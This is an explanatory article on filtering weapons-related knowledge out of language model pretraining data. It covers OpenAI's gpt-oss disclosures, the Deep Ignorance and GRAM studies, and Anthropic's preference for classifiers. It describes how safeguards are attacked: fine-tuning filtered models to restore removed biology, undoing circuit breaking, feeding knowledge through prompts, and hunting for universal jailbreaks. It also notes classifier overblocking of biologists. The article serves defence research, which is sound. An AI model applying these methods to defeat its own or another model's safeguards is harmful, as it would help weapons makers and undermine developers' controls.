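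Greenblatt was also less sure than OpenAI that the model was below High, giving a 25% chance that in retrospect it would count as having reached that level. Greenblatt still tentatively supported the release, expecting it to prevent more deaths than it caused in the long run, partly because safety researchers can study open models. Greenblatt estimated that the release would cause perhaps 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism, as an average over possible outcomes. These are one researcher's rough judgements, but they show that someone could accept most of OpenAI's test results and still think the risk substantial.

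Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed OpenAI's acknowledgement that it filters pretraining data but thought it gave too little detail to support strong conclusions. *Deep Ignorance* makes a similar criticism of developers in general. O'Brien expected that a company could share far more without revealing trade secrets. O'Brien works on the subject but had not known that OpenAI filtered GPT-4o's data. OpenAI had disclosed this a year earlier, in one line of a system card mostly about voice.

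Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies keep quiet about pretraining to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims. She objected in particular to the suggestion, which she associated with OpenAI, that the datasets are too large for anyone to know what is in them. The CBRN filter counts against that suggestion, because a company that can run a classifier over its training data can count what the classifier removes. Publishing the count would not reveal any hazardous text.

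### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI's descriptions of its newer models are less specific. For GPT-5, which came out two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI wrote of "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". It used almost the same words in July 2026 to introduce its account of GPT-5.6's training data. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers this even more briefly, mentioning a data processing pipeline and giving the reduction of personal information as the only example of what the pipeline does.

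OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European Union rules require, that it filtered the text "for quality and safety" and screened out illegal content using methods that may include keyword rules and classifiers. The summary does not mention CBRN, and OpenAI entered "N/A" in the optional box for other information about data processing.

OpenAI may still filter for CBRN material. "Safety" could easily include it, and a company that had built such a filter would have little reason to abandon it. But we can't tell from the wording whether OpenAI still uses the GPT-4o filter, or whether it has improved the filter as its models have become more capable.

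A new open-weight model would have been the natural occasion for OpenAI to give a fuller account of the filtering. It has since released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for safety classification (heise online, *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model*). They come in the same two sizes as gpt-oss and are apparently built on it. If so, they share its filtered pretraining data. None of the models that OpenAI listed as new releases between late September and early November 2026 is open-weight.

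## Is filtering enough to keep dangerous knowledge out of reach?

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed weapons-related biology. They published the models, whereas Anthropic did not release the matched models it compared, and OpenAI released a filtered model with no unfiltered version for comparison. The researchers spent much of the study trying to restore the missing knowledge to the filtered models.

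### A filter that outsiders can test

The filter starts with a list of keywords, such as "pathogen", which a language model compiled from about 24,000 biology documents collected for the WMDP project. Training documents that contain at least two of these terms go to a small classifier, which separates hazardous documents from those that merely touch on the subject. Searching for keywords takes little computing, and fewer than one document in ten reaches the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% of the amount needed for training.

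The list affected the finished models more than the classifier did. In the main stage of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every document that the list flagged, 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier to restore harmless documents only in the milder of their two filters, and only in a short final stage of training on selected text. This cut the share removed in that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

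Dropping every document with two suspect terms presumably removed a lot of ordinary microbiology from the training data, but the models' scores on high-school and college biology barely changed. On the version of WMDP that hides the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. This is a much larger effect than the one-third reduction Chen and colleagues measured on the original test.

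O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same WMDP documents that had supplied the keywords, which is close to giving them back the text the filter removed. The attack lasted 10,000 steps and used about 300 million tokens, roughly 0.06% of the amount used in the original training. The filtered models regained some of the knowledge but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after training had failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had undone circuit breaking, but it restored none of the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

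Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect finding good data to be harder for attackers. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous text would require rarer expertise. That seems plausible for unpublished know-how, but less so for published virology, which the filter also removes.

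The filtered models could also use knowledge they lacked if someone put it in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using supplied information, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences in the study stopped every attack.

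O'Brien and colleagues tried, without success, to go beyond filtering by training models on hazardous documents rewritten with false biology. They hoped that learning the wrong facts would make the models harder to teach the right ones. Instead, the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned enough about the subject to guess better.

### Does filtering hold up as models grow?

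A model with 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards, and a larger one might learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses. But published experiments so far show that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Stanford and Alec Radford, an independent researcher, filtered medicine out of training data as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, while trying to preserve the neighbouring biology. Their smallest models had 61 million parameters. They estimated that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model using about 1/7,000 of the computing, a 7,000-fold slowdown from filtering. When they removed whole documents instead of individual tokens, the slowdown was about 30-fold.

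These ratios make the difference in ability look larger than it is, because prediction improves very slowly with computing. As an illustration, suppose that a model's prediction error (its loss) falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computing used to train it. Then:

7,000^0.05 ≈ 1.56

30^0.05 ≈ 1.19

A 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown to a loss 19% higher. The models in the study also spanned only about a hundredfold range of compute, so the 7,000-fold ratio seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve well below the smallest model. The exam results are easier to interpret. Filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering made them slightly worse at biology.

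Rathi and Radford measured how hard an attack is separately from these two ratios, by fine-tuning the models on medical text until they caught up with the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the best form of token filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading unlearning method, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a far bigger advantage for document filtering, but they compared it with different methods and didn't require the attacked model to catch up fully. It therefore remains rather uncertain how durable document filtering is.

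*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 5 billion parameters. The paper suggests that when a small model gets better at predicting virology papers, it is mostly learning how language works in general, which it can also learn from filtered text. A larger model learns more virology, so it loses more when virology is filtered out.

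Results from specialised biological models are less encouraging about filtering's resistance to attacks. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models that predict protein sequences rather than text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, with little effect on others, and the damage grew with model size. But further training on viral proteins restored nearly all the lost performance with a modest amount of compute. Larger models needed more compute, which Maiwald and colleagues think could become a substantial obstacle for models much larger than those they tested. It was not a substantial obstacle for any of their models, the largest of which had 3 billion parameters.

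Developers may be able to make it harder for an attacker to teach a filtered model what was removed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also, at intervals during pretraining, trained the model to predict such text badly. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they did after filtering alone. Nobody has yet published a test of this method on weapons-related knowledge or on a model close to the size of the leading ones.

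### Why Anthropic chose classifiers instead

In early 2026 Jerry Wei explained publicly why Anthropic had decided against filtering as a protection against chemical and biological weapons after looking into it. Removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively little effect on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought that making a model truly unhelpful to a weapons maker would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the loss to science could outweigh the gain in safety. Wei also expected filtering to become less useful as models do their own research instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic had tried filtering that kind of data too, but the results did not give it enough assurance.

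Wei favoured constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic can update when a new jailbreak appears. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the newer system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run a model, compared with 23.7% for the first version. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on many dangerous questions. However, the refusal rate is an average over all users, so it is a poor guide to the effect on biologists, who were hit hardest by the overblocking on Fable 5.

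Kyle O'Brien welcomed Wei's account but thought it contained too little evidence to count heavily against filtering. Wei had not said how carefully Anthropic built its filters, how much harmless biology knowledge was lost, or whether its tests resembled textbook questions or real tasks. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with. In O'Brien's own work, adding extra data on general biology had made up for most of the loss in harmless knowledge.

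O'Brien also questioned whether every user needs the same model. A company could give nearly everyone a filtered model with biology knowledge up to about the first year of a PhD. It could then train a copy on the removed text and offer that copy to registered biologists. Rathi and Radford make a similar suggestion and expect the extra training to be fairly efficient for a developer. Whatever Anthropic decides about Claude, the developer of an open-weight model can't rely on classifiers.

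### The problem of models that look things up

Wei's point about research would apply even to a perfect filter. With web search, a model whose weights contain nothing about a dangerous technique might still find a description and help someone follow it. The company would need a classifier or some other monitor to stop it, and a monitor good enough to do that might make the filter unnecessary.

A filter could still be worth having as a second layer, because monitors fail, as Anthropic's did with its contractors. Rathi and Radford add that filtering may make monitoring easier, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge has to reason its way to an answer at length, which gives a classifier more text to analyze.

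With an open-weight model, there may be no monitor at all. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues played down the danger, arguing that a person who can find a hazardous document could read it without the model's help. By autumn 2026 O'Brien no longer found this persuasive. O'Brien could already program, yet got enormous help from AI agents that ran experiments around the clock, so assistance can be valuable even to someone who could do the work alone. O'Brien now worried that the 2025 paper had made filtering look too good, and wanted open-weight developers to invest in defences that also stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its prompt.

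### How far can both accounts be right?

The published experiments tested different kinds of filtering from one another, and none of them reproduces Anthropic's situation:

| Study | What the filter removed | Largest model | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | CBRN weapons material | "Medium", size undisclosed | WMDP |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion parameters | Stricter versions of WMDP |
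| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Prediction of medical text, exam questions |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Predictions about viral proteins |

Much of the conflict comes from how broad each filter was. O'Brien's keyword list removed about one document in twelve, so it was closer to Wei's broad filtering than to narrow filtering. Rathi and Radford tried to remove a whole profession's knowledge. Anthropic's published filter targeted only weapons material, and its modest result fits Wei's description of narrow filtering.

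O'Brien and Wei also set different standards. O'Brien and colleagues looked for a model that couldn't answer WMDP questions from memory but could still pass college biology. Wei wanted a model that wouldn't help a weapons maker even when the model could search for information, but would still be useful to working scientists. A filter could easily meet O'Brien's standard and fail Wei's.

Model size is a weaker explanation. The published trends favour filtering as models grow, although none extends to models as large as Claude. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if sufficiently capable models learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through. Anthropic may have seen this, but Wei did not say so. Without the company's data, outsiders can't tell whether its filters ran into a basic limit of filtering or just weren't very good.

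### Putting the knowledge in removable modules

Anthropic has since helped develop a method that might avoid some of the harm to science. In work led by the company AE Studio, Roland and colleagues trained a single model whose dual-use knowledge can be switched on or off. They call the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It builds on gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024 and Shilov and colleagues developed further in 2025. Gradient routing controls which weights change in response to which training text, so that knowledge of a subject collects in a known part of the network.

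GRAM adds a small module for each dual-use subject to every layer of the network, beside the much larger core that all subjects share. A layer's output is the sum of whatever is switched on:

output = core(x) + m₁ × virology(x) + m₂ × cybersecurity(x) + …

Here x is the input to the layer, and each m is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). When the model trains on a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module make predictions together, and the module always learns from the batch. In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues let the core learn from about half of these batches too, because this makes the model better at the subject, though it makes the separation less clean. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simplified description in which the core stays frozen. After training, the developer can delete the module or leave it on for trusted users.

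For that experiment they trained a model of 800 million parameters with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Each module can be switched on or off, which gives 16 possible configurations. Switching a module off worked about as well as never training on its subject, and the model kept its other abilities. Training a separate filtered model for each of the five configurations they compared would have taken five times as much compute as training the single modular model. A simpler method, training small add-on adapters after the main training, did about as well, but it got worse when several adapters were on at once.

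GRAM had a clearer advantage when the researchers labelled only half the training text by subject. A filter misses unlabelled virology, and the whole model learns from it. In GRAM, much of this knowledge apparently still ends up in the virology module, because that module already specialises in the subject. With the relevant modules off, GRAM predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. This could matter in practice, since no developer can label a web-sized corpus perfectly.

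The method's results were close to those of filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although Roland and colleagues did only one training run at each of the two largest. They tested it against a fairly weak attacker, who had about half a million tokens of text on the missing subject, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They don't know whether the separation would survive post-training.

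Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. If the method worked at full scale, a company could produce O'Brien's two versions, one for the public and one for vetted biologists, without a second round of training. A developer could also delete the modules before releasing a model's weights. But GRAM would not stop a model from looking things up, and some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with ordinary science for any method to separate.

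### Advice to developers of open models

Expert assessments in 2026 generally recommend filtering as one protection among several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, calls filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities and promising for making open-weight models harder to tamper with. It also warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes training data curation, which includes filtering, as a state-of-the-art way to keep models benign when people modify them.

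In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can create a durable safeguard, but filtering out niche scientific topics, or tendencies such as toxicity, does not. O'Brien and colleagues had suggested this may be because a model needs precise facts to help with virology but not to be rude. Casper and colleagues also cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective, though the comparison with o4-mini mainly tested downsampling. They leave open whether larger models need more thorough filtering and whether a model can infer dangerous facts from harmless documents.

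*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives developers the most detailed advice. Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the most durable defences available but call it "not a complete defense". They rely on the usual argument that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned, but the fine-tuning experiments show that a user can sometimes teach it to the model.

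These assessments are not fully independent of the research they assess, because Casper and O'Brien led the *Deep Ignorance* study and Casper commented on a draft of the framework. Still, filtering is not sufficient grounds for releasing a model under the framework. Developers should judge the risk of maliciously fine-tuned versions, and restrict or stage the release if that risk is more than minor. Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 by letting vetted security partners test the model before it published the full weights.
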